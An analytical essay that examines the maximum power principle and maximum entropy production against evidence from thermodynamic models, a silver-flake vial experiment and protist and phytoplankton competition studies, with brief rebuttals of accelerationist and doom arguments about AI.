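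In their slides, Hall and McWhirter answer Glazier and other critics with Odum's reply to an earlier critic. Odum denied inferring facts about living things from machines, and said that both were special cases of a general theory of energy. Hall and McWhirter also argue that the power principle already includes efficiency. On newly cleared ground, where much of the sunlight goes unused, it favours plants that spread quickly. Once plants have covered the ground, it favours those that use energy more efficiently. This is a plausible account of how a forest develops, but it lets defenders count both fast, wasteful growth and slow, efficient growth as support for the principle.

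### Can evidence count against the principle?

The words "useful" and "under prevailing constraints" make the principle hard to refute. If a species that uses a lot of energy dies out, a defender can reply that the energy was not useful or that the constraints favoured efficiency. Hall has written that Odum never really tested the principle and sometimes called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly.

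In their 2023 defence of the principle, Hall and McWhirter rely heavily on history. They list machines of increasing power, from a person pushing a lever in 3000 BC (0.05 horsepower) to a steam engine in 1800 (40 horsepower) and a coal-fired power plant in 1973 (nearly 1.5 million horsepower). They also cite research by Lenton and colleagues on six energy revolutions, three in the history of life and three in human history, from an early form of photosynthesis to the Industrial Revolution. Each brought more energy into the living world or human societies.

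This history shows that power use has grown, but not that greater power decided which competitors survived. To show that it did, researchers would also have to count the machines and societies that used a lot of power and failed. Hall and McWhirter's evidence from rivers is weaker still. They argue that winding streams support the principle because they collect and dissipate more free energy, but the water would release its energy faster by a more direct route. Streams also don't reproduce, so natural selection cannot explain their shape.

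Hall and McWhirter make a better case when they specify the constraints. They predict that abundant energy and materials favour lower efficiency and that scarcity favours higher efficiency. Odum applied this idea to nations. He thought that a society that held back from using fossil fuels would be overtaken while the fuels were abundant, but that more efficient societies would have the advantage once the fuels ran down.

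Such predictions are testable if researchers decide in advance which resource is scarce and how they will measure useful power. Laboratory competitions between species can meet these conditions. Inferring from a species' survival that it must have had the most useful power is not a test.

### Gianinetti's reappraisal

Gianinetti accepts part of this criticism and calls the simplest form of the principle a truism. If two microbes live on the same dish and everything else is equal, the one that uses food for growth faster will, by definition, grow more. The principle has more to explain once the dish is full and one microbe can expand only at the other's expense. Predicting the winner from growth rates would then require assuming that the fastest grower is also the best competitor, which Gianinetti says is usually wrong.

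Grasslands and forests illustrate the problem. Both intercept most of the available sunlight, and grass grows faster because wood takes more energy to make. Yet trees gradually replace grass where the climate and soil suit them, unless fire or grazing prevents it. Trees are taller, so they catch the light first, and most herbivores on the ground can't reach their leaves. Gianinetti adds that if the fastest growers always won, bacteria and similar microbes would dominate every habitat and complex organisms would never have evolved.

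He therefore restates the principle: the system that uses free energy fastest while coping with its place in the food web and outcompeting its rivals will dominate. This version no longer wrongly predicts that grass will beat trees. But it is nearly circular, because a system that outcompetes its rivals will dominate them however fast it uses energy.

Gianinetti also finds "useful" energy elusive, and proposes using biomass, the mass of living matter, as a practical substitute. Dry plant tissue holds about 16–20 kilojoules per gram, so ecologists can estimate its energy content from its mass. But biomass measures stored energy rather than power, the rate at which energy flows. An old forest can hold a lot of biomass while adding hardly any, and Gianinetti acknowledges that growth no longer reflects energy flow in mature ecosystems. Peat can also build up because dead plants decay slowly,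 even if the living plants capture little energy. Biomass is most informative when the competitors live in the same place and the stored material helps them capture more energy, as a tree's trunk does.

The principle must also specify whose power selection maximises. Hall and McWhirter find both Lotka and Odum ambiguous about whether the process works on individual species or on whole systems. Gianinetti applies the principle at both levels and expects them to agree in the long run, because a species that damages its ecosystem eventually reduces its own supply, as when herbivores strip the land of plants and go hungry. He thinks humans have escaped this check, increasing their own power while greatly reducing the power and stability of the biosphere. On his account, one species can gain power at the expense of the rest of life for a long time, and the principle sets no specific time limit.

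*Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* extends Lotka's principle to "organisms or artefacts" and to cultural as well as biological evolution. What selection acts on is less obvious for artefacts than for organisms. Power stations don't reproduce, and the decision to build another depends on prices, planning rules and demand for electricity as well as on how much power the existing one produces. A machine system that used its useful power to copy itself would be more like an organism. Lotka's condition would then apply to it too, so it could add to the total flow of energy only while spare free energy and suitable materials remained.

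## Does thermodynamics favour whatever dissipates most?

The maximum power principle counts only useful power. Maximum entropy production, a separate and disputed claim, drops this restriction. According to this claim, systems with a continuing supply of free energy settle into the states, or follow the paths, that produce entropy fastest. At a fixed temperature, these are the ones that dissipate most. If the claim were true, thermodynamics would favour a machine system that dissipated more than a forest, even if the machines did nothing useful with the energy.

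### A proposed fourth law

*Optimizing Our Patients' Entropy Production as Therapy* separates two versions of the claim. The first is that a system with several possible steady states settles into the one that produces entropy fastest. The second, which the theorist Rod Swenson proposed, is that at every moment a system takes whichever available path or combination of paths produces entropy fastest. Swenson (2023), in *A grand unified theory for the unification of physics*, calls this second version the fourth law of thermodynamics and uses it to link physics with life and mind.

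A pan of oil on a stove shows why the idea is appealing. Over low heat, the oil stays still and conducts heat upwards slowly. Over higher heat, it starts to circulate in regular cells, which carry heat upwards faster. The oil is now more ordered, and entropy production has risen. Swenson thinks order in general appears because ordered flow produces entropy faster than disordered flow.

Effective accelerationists similarly appeal to physics when they speak of following the "will of the universe". They believe that thermodynamics favours larger and smarter civilisations, which find more free energy and use it on a grander scale. They also expect conscious AI to outcompete AI without consciousness, which they think would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, though consciousness does not appear in any law of thermodynamics.

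A gloomier argument about AI starts from the same premise, that the universe moves towards maximum entropy as fast as it can, much as water finds the easiest way down a mountain. On this view, living things speed this up by building order locally and spreading, and software copies itself faster and with fewer resources than any organism, so the universe will come to favour AI over people. The supporting calculation contains a basic error, because it treats heat flowing into living things as lowering their entropy, when heat flowing into anything raises its entropy. The comparison with water also counts against the premise, because a ridge can hold a mountain lake far above the sea for thousands of years.

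Neither argument would tell people what to do even if its physics were right. Iron tends to rust, and people paint bridges.

### Why the second law sets a direction but no speed

The second law allows diamond to turn into graphite but doesn't set the speed. The same is true of burning gas, which *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* uses as an example to support maximum entropy production. Methane and oxygen react slowly when mixed, but a spark switches them irreversibly to hot combustion, which dissipates free energy much faster. Without a spark, the mixture can sit in a cold container for years. Once lit, the flame spreads because burning gas heats the gas beside it enough to ignite. The speed depends on that mechanism, and the total entropy the mixture could produce by burning was just as large before the spark.

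The distinction has an exact form. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, write the rates at which a small system jumps between two states as

forward rate = ψ × e<sup>s/2</sup>

backward rate = ψ × e<sup>−s/2</sup>

Here s is the entropy that a forward jump adds to the surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant (k<sub>B</sub>, about 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), and ψ measures how easily the system passes between the two states in either direction. Dividing the forward rate by the backward rate gives e<sup>s</sup>, because ψ cancels out. If s is 2, for example, the forward rate is 7.4 times the backward rate, whatever the value of ψ. A catalyst that multiplies ψ by a million makes jumps in both directions a million times faster without changing s.

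In some circuits, the current divides in the way that dissipates least. Suppose a steady current of 3 amps reaches a fork with a 1-ohm resistor on one branch and a 2-ohm resistor on the other. Two amps take the first branch and one takes the second, and together they dissipate 6 watts. An even split would dissipate 6.75 watts, and sending everything through the 2-ohm branch would dissipate 18. *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime* (2013) explains that principles of minimum and maximum entropy production can both exist because they concern different set-ups. The minimum principle takes each part's response to a force as given and lets the currents vary, while the maximum principle lets the responses vary. The paper also concludes that currents do not "tend to" maximise entropy production.

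The steady-state version has had some success with climates. In the 1970s, Garth Paltridge noticed that atmospheres seemed to maximise entropy production, as *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* recounts. Air can move heat in an enormous number of ways and switch freely between them. Organisms and machines have fewer options, because each must come from an earlier organism or an existing factory. *Survival of the Likeliest* therefore asks whether living things are free to reach a state of maximum entropy production, or whether natural selection is the kind of force that would prevent it.

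### England's minimum cost of making a copy

The physicist Jeremy England derived a bound that seems to connect dissipation directly with reproduction. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, considered anything that copies itself in surroundings at a steady temperature, such as a bacterium in warm broth. In its simplest form, the bound is

Δs<sub>tot</sub> ≥ ln(g/δ)

- Δs<sub>tot</sub> is the total entropy produced when one replicator makes one copy, in units of k<sub>B</sub>.
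- g is the number of copies each replicator makes per unit of time.
- δ is the rate at which each replicator turns back into the exact ingredients it came from.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The total entropy has two parts: the heat released, divided by temperature, and the change in entropy inside the system. Separating them gives the minimum heat per copy:

q ≥ k<sub>B</sub>T × [ln(g/δ) − Δs<sub>int</sub>]

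where q is the heat released, T is the absolute temperature, and Δs<sub>int</sub> is the internal change in entropy as ingredients become a new replicator and its by-products. The reasoning is the same as for the jump rates above. A process that produces little entropy runs backwards easily, so if copying happens far more often than its reverse, it must produce a lot.

In the 2012 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and has a half-life of four years. It has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole (a fixed, very large number of molecules), and the reaction that drives it supplies about 10. A more durable molecule has to release more energy to copy itself equally fast. DNA, with a half-life of some 30 million years, would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which the same reaction cannot supply.

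Rearranging the bound also gives an upper limit on growth, g ≤ δ × e<sup>Δs<sub>tot</sub></sup>. According to *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), one consequence of England's work is that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. But a higher limit doesn't mean that the replicator will actually grow faster.

Two imaginary replicators show why the bound cannot rank competitors. The first makes two copies an hour and reverts to its ingredients at a rate of one in a thousand per hour, so it must produce at least ln(2,000), or 7.6, units of entropy per copy. The second makes one copy an hour and reverts at a rate of one in a billion per hour, so it must produce at least 20.7 units per copy. Its minimum is higher than the first's both per copy and per hour, yet it multiplies half as fast. A third replicator could match the first in every respect except that it releases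 more heat. It would exceed the bound by more but grow no faster.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, makes a more basic objection. Suppose a molecule X can form from an ingredient A either spontaneously or by copying, in which an existing X helps turn A into another X. Both routes can also run backwards, and because they have the same start and finish, they have the same change in free energy and so the same ratio of forward to backward steps. If copying is the main way X forms, reversed copying must therefore be the main way X turns back into A. Reversed copying requires two Xs to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population, and a fixed rate δ per replicator can't describe it.

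Bacteria and other real replicators die at fairly steady rates, but they leave waste rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Copying and dying are therefore separate processes, and the entropy that one produces doesn't limit the speed of the other. England tried to connect them by assuming that breakdown into waste is faster than reversion to the starting materials. Kolchinsky points out that this assumption can fail even for England's own RNA example. When pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, is abundant, RNA can revert at about a minute per link in the chain, whereas water takes an estimated four years to break a link.

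For the bacterium *E. coli*, the minimum entropy a cell must produce to divide depends enormously on what counts as decay. England estimated the chance that every bond between the amino acids in a cell's proteins would break within one 20-minute generation. Kolchinsky quotes the 2013 figure as e<sup>−6.7 × 10<sup>10</sup></sup>, which implies a minimum of about 6.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> units of entropy per division. The cell produces about 3.3 × 10<sup>11</sup>, five times the minimum. But cells never die in that way. With their observed death rate of about five in 10,000 per generation, the minimum falls to 7.6 units, less than half of what a cell dissipates by splitting a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. A real bacterium produces more than 40 billion times this minimum, so the bound cannot help predict which of two strains will win.

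### When more dissipation makes things worse

A defender of maximum entropy production could accept all this and still expect living things to work better the more they dissipate. Baiesi and Maes looked for counterexamples in three models of processes that cells depend on.

Their first model describes kinesin, an ATP-powered protein that carries cargo along filaments inside cells. Using rates earlier researchers had fitted to experiments, they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar. Dissipation rose throughout, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. On its own, this is weak evidence about survival, since a cell with plenty of fuel may do better with a fast motor than an efficient one.

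The model of a biological clock is more informative because a clock's function is to keep regular time. Baiesi and Maes simulated a chemical reaction whose ingredients rise and fall in cycles, and varied ψ for one pair of forward and backward steps. Lowering ψ increased dissipation. The cycles were most regular at ψ = 0.84 and less regular at ψ = 0.68, even though the clock dissipated more there. In the third model, a sensor that adjusts itself to a changing signal, the error was smallest at an intermediate level of dissipation.

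They also give a simple formula for a particle that something pushes through obstacles. When the push has strength E, and a stronger push makes the particle more likely to get stuck, one possible case is

speed ∝ (1 − e<sup>−E</sup>)/E

dissipation ∝ 1 − e<sup>−E</sup>

Raising E from 1 to 5 increases dissipation by 57% but cuts the speed by more than two thirds. Something similar happens when a panicking crowd jams a doorway.

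Baiesi and Maes acknowledge that anyone can make a biological model perform worse by adding a wasteful process. Their examples are stronger because the extra dissipation comes from changing the conditions or speeds of steps the system already uses. These examples refute the rule that more dissipation always improves performance, but the two may still often rise together.

### Landauer's blowtorch

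Rolf Landauer made a related argument in 1975 about systems with two favoured states. One example is a ball that random jolts knock back and forth between two valleys separated by a ridge. Where the ball spends most of its time depends partly on the ridge. Heating one slope strengthens the jolts there and drives the ball across more often in one direction, even if nothing changes at the bottom of either valley. Measurements made only at the bottoms, including those of entropy production, therefore can't establish where the ball will spend most of its time.

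In *Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem*, Maes and Netočný (2012) proved a version of this idea for systems that jump between a finite number of states at a single temperature. If every route from one state to another releases heat, the system spends more time in the second state. But if one route releases heat and another absorbs it, the system can spend more time in either state. Changing ψ along the routes is enough to switch which state that is, even when the heat of every jump stays the same.

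The smallest example is a ring of three states. Suppose each clockwise jump releases the same amount of heat, and is four times as likely per second as the jump back. Making one link a hundred times slower in both directions gives these shares of time:

| Slow link | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| Between 3 and 1 | 6% | 19% | 75% |

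The state just before the slow link dominates, much as clockwise traffic on a ring road piles up just before roadworks. You can't predict which state will dominate from the heat of every jump without also knowing which link is slow.

Close to equilibrium, heat alone comes much nearer to determining the outcome, which may explain some of the appeal of entropy principles. Living things and factories operate far from equilibrium, so predicting what happens to them requires facts about barriers, catalysts and routes as well as thermodynamic quantities. These include genes in biology and supply chains in industry.

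### Two vials competing for one current

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) present the most direct experimental case for Swenson's law in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*. They put silver flakes into isopropanol, a common cleaning alcohol, in glass vials. Each vial held about 10 millilitres and had two steel needles 6 millimetres apart. A voltage between the needles polarises the flakes, so they attract each other and link into chains. When a chain bridges the gap, the vial's resistance drops sharply and a current flows, producing heat. A resistor between the voltage source and the vial limited the current.

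Han and colleagues started with single vials. In one run at 70 volts, a chain formed after about five minutes and the resistance fell roughly a hundredfold. Across 21 tabulated runs, the final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum the circuit allowed. They also tested silver nanowires. The time these took to form a chain could vary by a factor of up to a hundred at the same voltage, and halving the voltage made it about 90 times longer.

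For the competition, they connected two vials of flakes in parallel behind a single 500-kilohm resistor, so that both had the same voltage. They prepared the vials the same way, with nominally the same silver concentration and the same needles. In a typical run at 80 volts, both carried a small current for about 19 seconds. Then a chain formed in one vial, its current jumped, and the current in the other fell almost to zero and stayed there. Photographs show an arch of silver in the vial with the chain and no visible structure in the other.

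In 14 of the 15 tabulated runs, which ranged from 80 to 300 volts, one vial carried nearly all the current, between 94.6% and 99.7% of the calculated maximum. In the other run, at 300 volts, both vials formed chains, and they carried 54% and 44% of the maximum. Even then, one vial's current fell when the other's rose. In some runs, most of the current switched from one vial to the other. At 130 volts, for example, the first chain broke after about 140 to 150 seconds, and a chain then formed in the other vial. Han and colleagues think that chains break because the tiny contacts between flakes overheat.

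They interpret the results as evidence that nature selects the path that produces entropy fastest. On their account, a structure gains a kind of physical "fitness" by using up the voltage that rivals would need to form. Natural selection would then be one case of a wider physical selection, and the losing vial would resemble a species eliminated by competitive exclusion.

The experiments do show exclusion, and Han and colleagues explain it convincingly. A chain needs a high voltage to form, and the first chain lowers the voltage across both vials. If the time a chain takes to form depended on voltage for flakes as it does for nanowires, cutting the voltage to a tenth would make the second chain take about three million times longer, and the flakes would sink to the bottom long before then.

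But this mechanism gives the advantage to whichever vial forms a chain first, and it needs no law that favours dissipation. The vials had the same design, so the experiments never set a strong dissipator against a weak one. Chance differences in the positions of the flakes decided which vial formed a chain first, and that vial dissipated more as a result. The changes of lead fit this explanation too, since the second vial could take over when the first vial's chain broke. A better test would use one mixture that forms poor conductors quickly and another that forms good conductors slowly. If the slow mixture regularly overtook the fast one, that would be evidence for selection by dissipation.

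The outcome didn't maximise dissipation either. Two chains in parallel would have a lower combined resistance than one, so they would draw more current and produce more heat. Han and colleagues concede that the steady-state version of maximum entropy production predicts two chains, and that explaining why only one forms seems to require an extra constraint. They argue that Swenson's version fits better because it applies at each moment rather than to the final state. Yet once one chain exists, adding a second would still increase total dissipation, so their argument works only if it takes the voltage needed to form a chain as a constraint, and that constraint then explains why a second chain doesn't form.

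They also suggest that competition made the winner conduct slightly better, since the final current averaged 97.6% of the maximum with two vials and 96.6% with one, though they note that this difference is within the scatter of the data. The difference also comes from combining runs made under different conditions. Every competition used the 500-kilohm resistor and at least 80 volts, but some single-vial runs used a smaller resistor or a lower voltage. The eight single-vial runs that match the competition conditions averaged 98.0%, so competition brought no visible gain.

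A further problem is whose dissipation counts. The resistor and the silver share the voltage, so the heat shifts from one to the other as the chain improves. For a single vial, with the greatest possible total dissipation set at 100%, the figures are:

| Current, as a share of the maximum | Total dissipation | Dissipation inside the vial |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 96.6% | 96.6% | 3.3% |

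Dissipation inside the vial peaks when the vial's resistance equals the resistor's, as in the matched-load calculation, and then falls towards zero while total dissipation approaches its maximum. A mature winning chain therefore produces very little heat itself. Han and colleagues recognise this and insist that any such principle specify whether it applies to the structure, its energy supply or both. They compare the shift to human history, in which power stations and factories have come to dissipate far more than human bodies.

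They extend the comparison to the future with the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. They extrapolate growth of about 1.5% a year and predict that humanity will use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun by about 2600, and as much as the Sun's whole output by about 4100. They call this rise a thermodynamic trajectory rather than a cultural choice. The silver experiment doesn't support that, because the voltage source and the resistor set the maximum in every run, and no chain ever built a second source.

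The experiments are more useful for thinking about exclusion. One system can exclude another with the same design by reaching a shared supply first and drawing it down. Han and colleagues mention a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would intercept sunlight before it reached life on Earth. The harm would come from the collectors' position and the amount of light they blocked, even if they wasted almost none of the energy.

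### Would maximum entropy production leave any biomass?

Gianinetti objects that if living systems maximised entropy production, there would be no biomass. Wood, leaves and flesh store free energy that has not yet become heat. He thinks selection favours organisms that dissipate less of the energy they capture, because they have more left for maintenance, growth and reproduction.

The objection works against Swenson's version of the claim. A young forest stores perhaps 1% of the sunlight it absorbs as new tissue, while dark bare soil immediately turns all the light it absorbs into heat. If both absorb the same amount of light, the soil dissipates slightly more at that moment. A defender can answer that the trees will later spread their leaves and absorb more light than the soil could, but Swenson's law is supposed to operate at every instant.

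The objection fails against the steady-state version. In a mature forest, wood rots about as fast as it grows, so the forest dissipates free energy about as fast as it captures it while holding a large store of it. The trees may even increase total dissipation. *Survival of the Likeliest* points out that a patch of grass or a pond full of plankton absorbs more sunlight, and so produces more entropy, than bare rock or a sterile pool.

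However, that comparison depends heavily on what the rock is like. New asphalt absorbs about 95% of sunlight, and grass about 75%. Even allowing for the higher temperature of asphalt on a summer day, an asphalt car park produces more entropy than a lawn. Yet grass spreads through cracks in neglected car parks because it uses some of its free energy to make more grass, whereas asphalt spreads only when someone lays more of it.

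Hall and McWhirter quote Odum as regarding maximum entropy production as another way of describing maximum power only when the products of power use feed back into generating more power. A wildfire dissipates in hours the energy a forest took decades to store, and then goes out. Plants then regrow from seeds and roots that did not burn.

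## What have direct tests of the maximum power principle found?

Ecologists have rarely tested the maximum power principle directly. Chapman and colleagues reviewed 520 papers that cited Lotka's first 1922 paper or Odum and Pinkerton's 1955 paper, and listed only 11 ecological studies that applied or tested the principle. Three of the 11 used an amount of free energy instead of power, and three used Odum's emergy. Two more were models, and one reexamined old fieldwork. The remaining two provide laboratory evidence about what persists. They are John DeLong's 2008 study of competing protists and a 2006 study of small aquatic communities by Cai, Montague and Davis.

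### What makes a test fair?

To test the principle fairly, researchers must measure power before they know the outcome. Suppose two microbes share a dish, and after a month one has 900 million cells and the other 100 million. The first probably uses more energy in total, but only because it won. Researchers can avoid this problem by growing each species alone and measuring its power. They must also decide in advance what counts as useful power, so that the principle isn't true by definition.

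The test also needs a rival prediction. For two species that share a limiting resource, the usual rival is the R* ("R-star") rule, which predicts that the species able to survive on the least of the resource will win. Ju and DeAngelis (2008) compare this rule with maximum energy flux in *The R*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*. A contest can separate the two rules only if they predict different winners. The ecologist Robert MacArthur's prediction that communities waste less energy over time, which Ghedini, Loreau and colleagues examine in *Testing MacArthur's minimisation principle*, is hardly a rival to maximum power. If the energy supply is fixed, wasting less leaves more useful power, so evidence for one idea would be evidence for the other.

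Finally, a test must have a possible result that would count against the principle, and enough contests to rule out luck. With two possible winners per contest, someone guessing at random would pick the winner of three contests in a row one time in eight, and of five in a row one time in 32.

*Metabolic traits predict the effects of warming on phytoplankton competition* tested a model that predicted the winners of competition between algae from their maximum growth rates at different temperatures. The model predicted that *Chlamydomonas* would keep its advantage over *Ankistrodesmus* at every temperature, but that the advantage between *Ankistrodesmus* and *Chlorella* would reverse as the water warmed. Competition experiments with six replicates at each temperature agreed with both predictions. The second prediction was risky because a reversal at a particular temperature is hard to get right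 by accident. But the model used growth rates, not useful power, so its success doesn't show whether the maximum power principle would have done as well.

### Contests between protists

In *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments*, DeLong reanalysed experiments that G. F. Gause, John Vandermeer, and Jeremy Fox and Peter Morin had run with protists, single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*. The finding stated in his title is the most direct support the principle has, because real organisms competed and the people who ran the experiments were not trying to confirm the principle.

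He estimated power from metabolism and body size. The reasoning behind such an estimate is simple:

population power = number of cells × power used by each cell

Larger cells use more power, though usually not in proportion to their size. In the cultures DeLong and Vasseur (2012) grew for *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function*, the average *Paramecium aurelia* had 1.7 times the volume of the average *Colpidium striatum*. If power use scales with size raised to the exponent 3/4, a common rule for animals, each *Paramecium* uses about 1.5 times as much power as each *Colpidium*. The *Colpidium* population would then use more power than the *Paramecium* population whenever it had more than about 1.5 times as many cells.

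Any measure of a population's power therefore includes its abundance. If the abundance data come from the mixed culture, the prediction is circular, because abundance there is the outcome being predicted. Data from species grown alone avoid this circularity, but a correct prediction may still depend more on abundance than on metabolism. A species that reaches high numbers on a given food supply might win for reasons that have little to do with how fast each cell uses energy. Predicting the same contests from abundance alone, and then from biomass alone, would show whether adding metabolic rate gets any more of them right.

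Crowding makes the estimate less reliable. DeLong and Hanson (2009), in *Density-Dependent Individual and Population-Level Metabolic Rates*, found that each cell's metabolic rate falls as the population becomes denser and food per cell runs short, in some cases to a tenth of its uncrowded value. Slowed that much, 1,000 cells use less power than 200 uncrowded cells of the same size, but an estimate based only on cell size and number would rank the 1,000 cells higher.

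DeLong and Vasseur later measured energy use in mixed cultures directly. They kept *Paramecium* and *Colpidium* in small dishes of bacteria for 15 days, with six dishes for each species alone and six for both together, and added fresh bacteria three times a week. The two species coexisted and seemed to divide the food, with *Paramecium* eating larger bacteria and *Colpidium* smaller ones. In standard theory, such a pair should capture more food than either species could alone. But the mixed dishes held no more living matter than expected if the species had not divided the food, and they used oxygen at about the same rate as the single-species dishes.

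The results fit the maximum power principle well enough for competition between the two species. Each used about as much oxygen as the other when alone, so under the principle neither should have had an edge, and neither eliminated the other. The results seem to fit less well for the community as a whole, because a wider range of food did not increase power. DeLong and Vasseur suspect that the species interfered with each other, though they did not measure interference. They also took only one oxygen reading per dish, so they could have missed a small gain.

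They compared their result with seven earlier cases of coexisting protists. In four of the eight pairs, including their own, the two species together had no more biomass than the more productive one could reach alone. Three pairs did so well together that the species may have been helping each other. One pair, *Colpidium striatum* and *Paramecium tetraurelia*, appears twice in the comparison. Relative to what each species reached alone, the pair did better than expected at 22 °C and worse at 30 °C.

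The four unproductive pairs are evidence against the idea that selection always pushes communities towards the largest possible biomass. They are weaker evidence against maximum power, because biomass measures stored energy, not the rate of energy flow. Coexisting pairs are also unusual, since most contests between protists end with one species dying out. Those contests cannot show whether a lasting mixture would have had more power.

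### Communities that control their own light

Cai, Montague and Davis tested Lotka's claim about unused energy in microcosms, which are small communities kept in laboratory containers. They asked whether communities that tap a new energy source persist. According to Chapman and colleagues, the pH of the water controlled the hours of light each day.

Photosynthesis takes carbon dioxide out of water and raises the pH, while respiration puts it back and lowers the pH. Because the pH controls the lamp, organisms can change how much light they receive by changing the pH of the water. This setup meets Lotka's condition that unused free energy must be available, and the experimenter can record the extra light as it arrives instead of inferring it from which organisms survive.

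More hours of light would not be enough to show selection, though. If the lamp came on at low pH and went off at high pH, respiration would switch it on and photosynthesis would switch it off. The hours of light would then depend on how fast those two processes ran, even if the mix of species stayed the same. Evidence for selection would have to include a shift towards species that keep the lamp on, without the same shift in matching containers where a timer controls the lamp.

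Another difficulty is that algae spending energy to change the pH bring light to everything in the container, including competitors that spent nothing. Selection within the container could therefore favour those competitors even while the whole community gained from the extra light. Letting whole communities seed new containers, with those that captured more light seeding more, would test the principle at the community level more directly.

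### Evolution in crowded cultures

In the protist experiments, existing species competed with each other, but selection can also change the species themselves. In *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production*, Briddon, Estevens and Ghedini (2025) measured how the energy use of four species of marine phytoplankton changed over four and a half months. Some populations lived only with their own species, while others shared a beaker with the other three. Each species in a shared beaker had its own dialysis bag, which let nutrients through but kept the cells apart.

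After 9 and 17 weeks, the team moved samples into flasks without competing species and followed them for 25 days. Three of the species had evolved to produce a greater total volume of cells, by growing either more cells or larger ones. This happened whether or not they had lived with other species. Photosynthesis and respiration had also changed, so cells in a crowded flask kept a larger surplus of energy and went on growing faster.

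This is close to what the maximum power principle predicts, and the researchers measured energy flow instead of estimating it from size. However, they designed the experiment to test a different theory, about how crowding shapes growth and reproduction. They compared crowded populations at week 9 and week 17, with no uncrowded populations to show how much of the change came from competition. They also calculated the energy surplus as photosynthesis minus respiration, which leaves out energy spent on upkeep, though Odum and Pinkerton counted upkeep as useful.

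The fourth species, *Nannochloropsis*, would have been a better test, because the principle should predict from measurements made at the start which species will lose. *Nannochloropsis* began to decline after week 7, especially where it shared a beaker with the others, and Briddon and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

Harris, Hall and Lugo tested the hypothesis outside the laboratory in *A test of the maximum power hypothesis along an elevational gradient*. They studied the Luquillo Mountains of Puerto Rico, where conditions change with elevation, allowing researchers to compare forests under different natural constraints. But forests at different elevations do not compete for the same sunlight. Gianinetti argues that comparisons of power make sense only between systems that could occupy the same place, which rules out comparing a deep-sea community with the Amazon rainforest. By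 that standard, a gradient can show where power is high, but not whether a more powerful forest outcompeted a less powerful one at any given elevation.

### How can researchers tell optimisation from chance?

In most ecosystems, researchers can measure only one outcome. Odum surveyed energy flow through Silver Springs in the 1950s, and later writers have read his survey as an early test of the principle. But measurements of a single spring could not show whether its power was unusually high, because there was nothing to compare them with.

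*A null model for testing thermodynamic optimization in ecological systems* (Doyle, Carusela and colleagues, 2011) proposes a way to calculate the missing alternatives. A null model describes what to expect if the supposed principle has no effect. The researcher starts with a mathematical model of the population or ecosystem and a list of constraints, generates many random versions that satisfy the constraints, calculates the thermodynamic quantity of interest for each, and sees where the real system falls among them. If only 1% of the random versions had more power than the real system, chance would be a poor explanation for its high power, but if 40% did, its power would need no special explanation.

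Their example is an imaginary population of mammals weighing about 100 grams. The animals live for up to 1.3 years, divided into ten age classes, and breed from the fifth. For each class i, s<sub>i</sub> is the share of animals that survive to the next class and f<sub>i</sub> is the number of young each one produces. The first constraint is that the population neither grows nor shrinks:

1 = f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>s<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + …

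This means that each newborn leaves one successor on average. With only two classes, and breeding only in the second, the population would stay steady if half the young survived and each survivor had two offspring, or if a quarter survived and each had four. The second constraint gives every version the same total energy flow, so they differ only in how much of it they dissipate.

The random populations had a fairly sharp lower limit on dissipation and a long tail of high values. A real population near the lower limit would support the idea that living things minimise dissipation, and one far into the tail would support maximum entropy production. Doyle and colleagues had no real population to compare with the random ones, so they demonstrated the method but did not test either idea.

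The same set-up would not test maximum power either, because it fixes the energy flow and so can't show whether a population takes in as much as it could. It also counts the heat from an animal's metabolism as dissipation, although some of that metabolism is upkeep. A test of maximum power would have to let intake vary up to an independently measured limit and separate useful power from the rest.

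The results also depend on which alternatives the computer generates. Drawing survival rates evenly between 0 and 1 produces many populations that lose more than half their animals in each age class of about seven weeks. A real population could look well organised next to these simply because its members are healthy. The choice of constraints can also skew the results. Doyle and colleagues treat the constraints as part of the hypothesis and suggest adding more if the first few reveal no optimisation, but someone who kept adding them until the population looked optimal would again be explaining every result by "prevailing constraints". Choosing the constraints with one population and testing them on another would prevent this.

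### How far do the results carry?

Protists in a dish are good for testing the principle because the experimenter chooses the competitors, supplies the food and keeps the temperature steady, which removes most of what makes nature hard to predict. Gianinetti points out that in the wild it is often impossible to list and compare all the alternatives before they exist. The competitors in these experiments also ate the same bacteria or drew on the same nutrients. None of the experiments tested an organism against a rival made of different materials and fed by a different supply.

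Phytoplankton also reproduce much faster than trees. They can double about once a day, and Briddon and colleagues estimated that their 17-week experiment covered roughly 120 generations. For a tree that first sets seed at 20, that many generations would take 2,400 years, during which the climate, the soil and the competitors would all change. An advantage in power may therefore not last long enough to decide the competition in a forest, even if it would in a flask.

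In animals, the advantage of a fast metabolism can depend on local conditions. *Metabolic phenotype mediates the outcome of competitive interactions* describes two opposite responses to crowding: some individuals slow their metabolism to get by on less food, while those with a fast metabolism can be bolder and more aggressive, and so win more food. Pettersen, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolic rate, context‐dependent selection, and the competition‐colonization trade‐off*, measured selection on the metabolic rate of a marine invertebrate in the wild. Selection favoured a higher rate where other species competed with it than where there were no competitors, though the two environments were only a few centimetres apart.

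## When does the heavier energy user win, and when does the frugal one?

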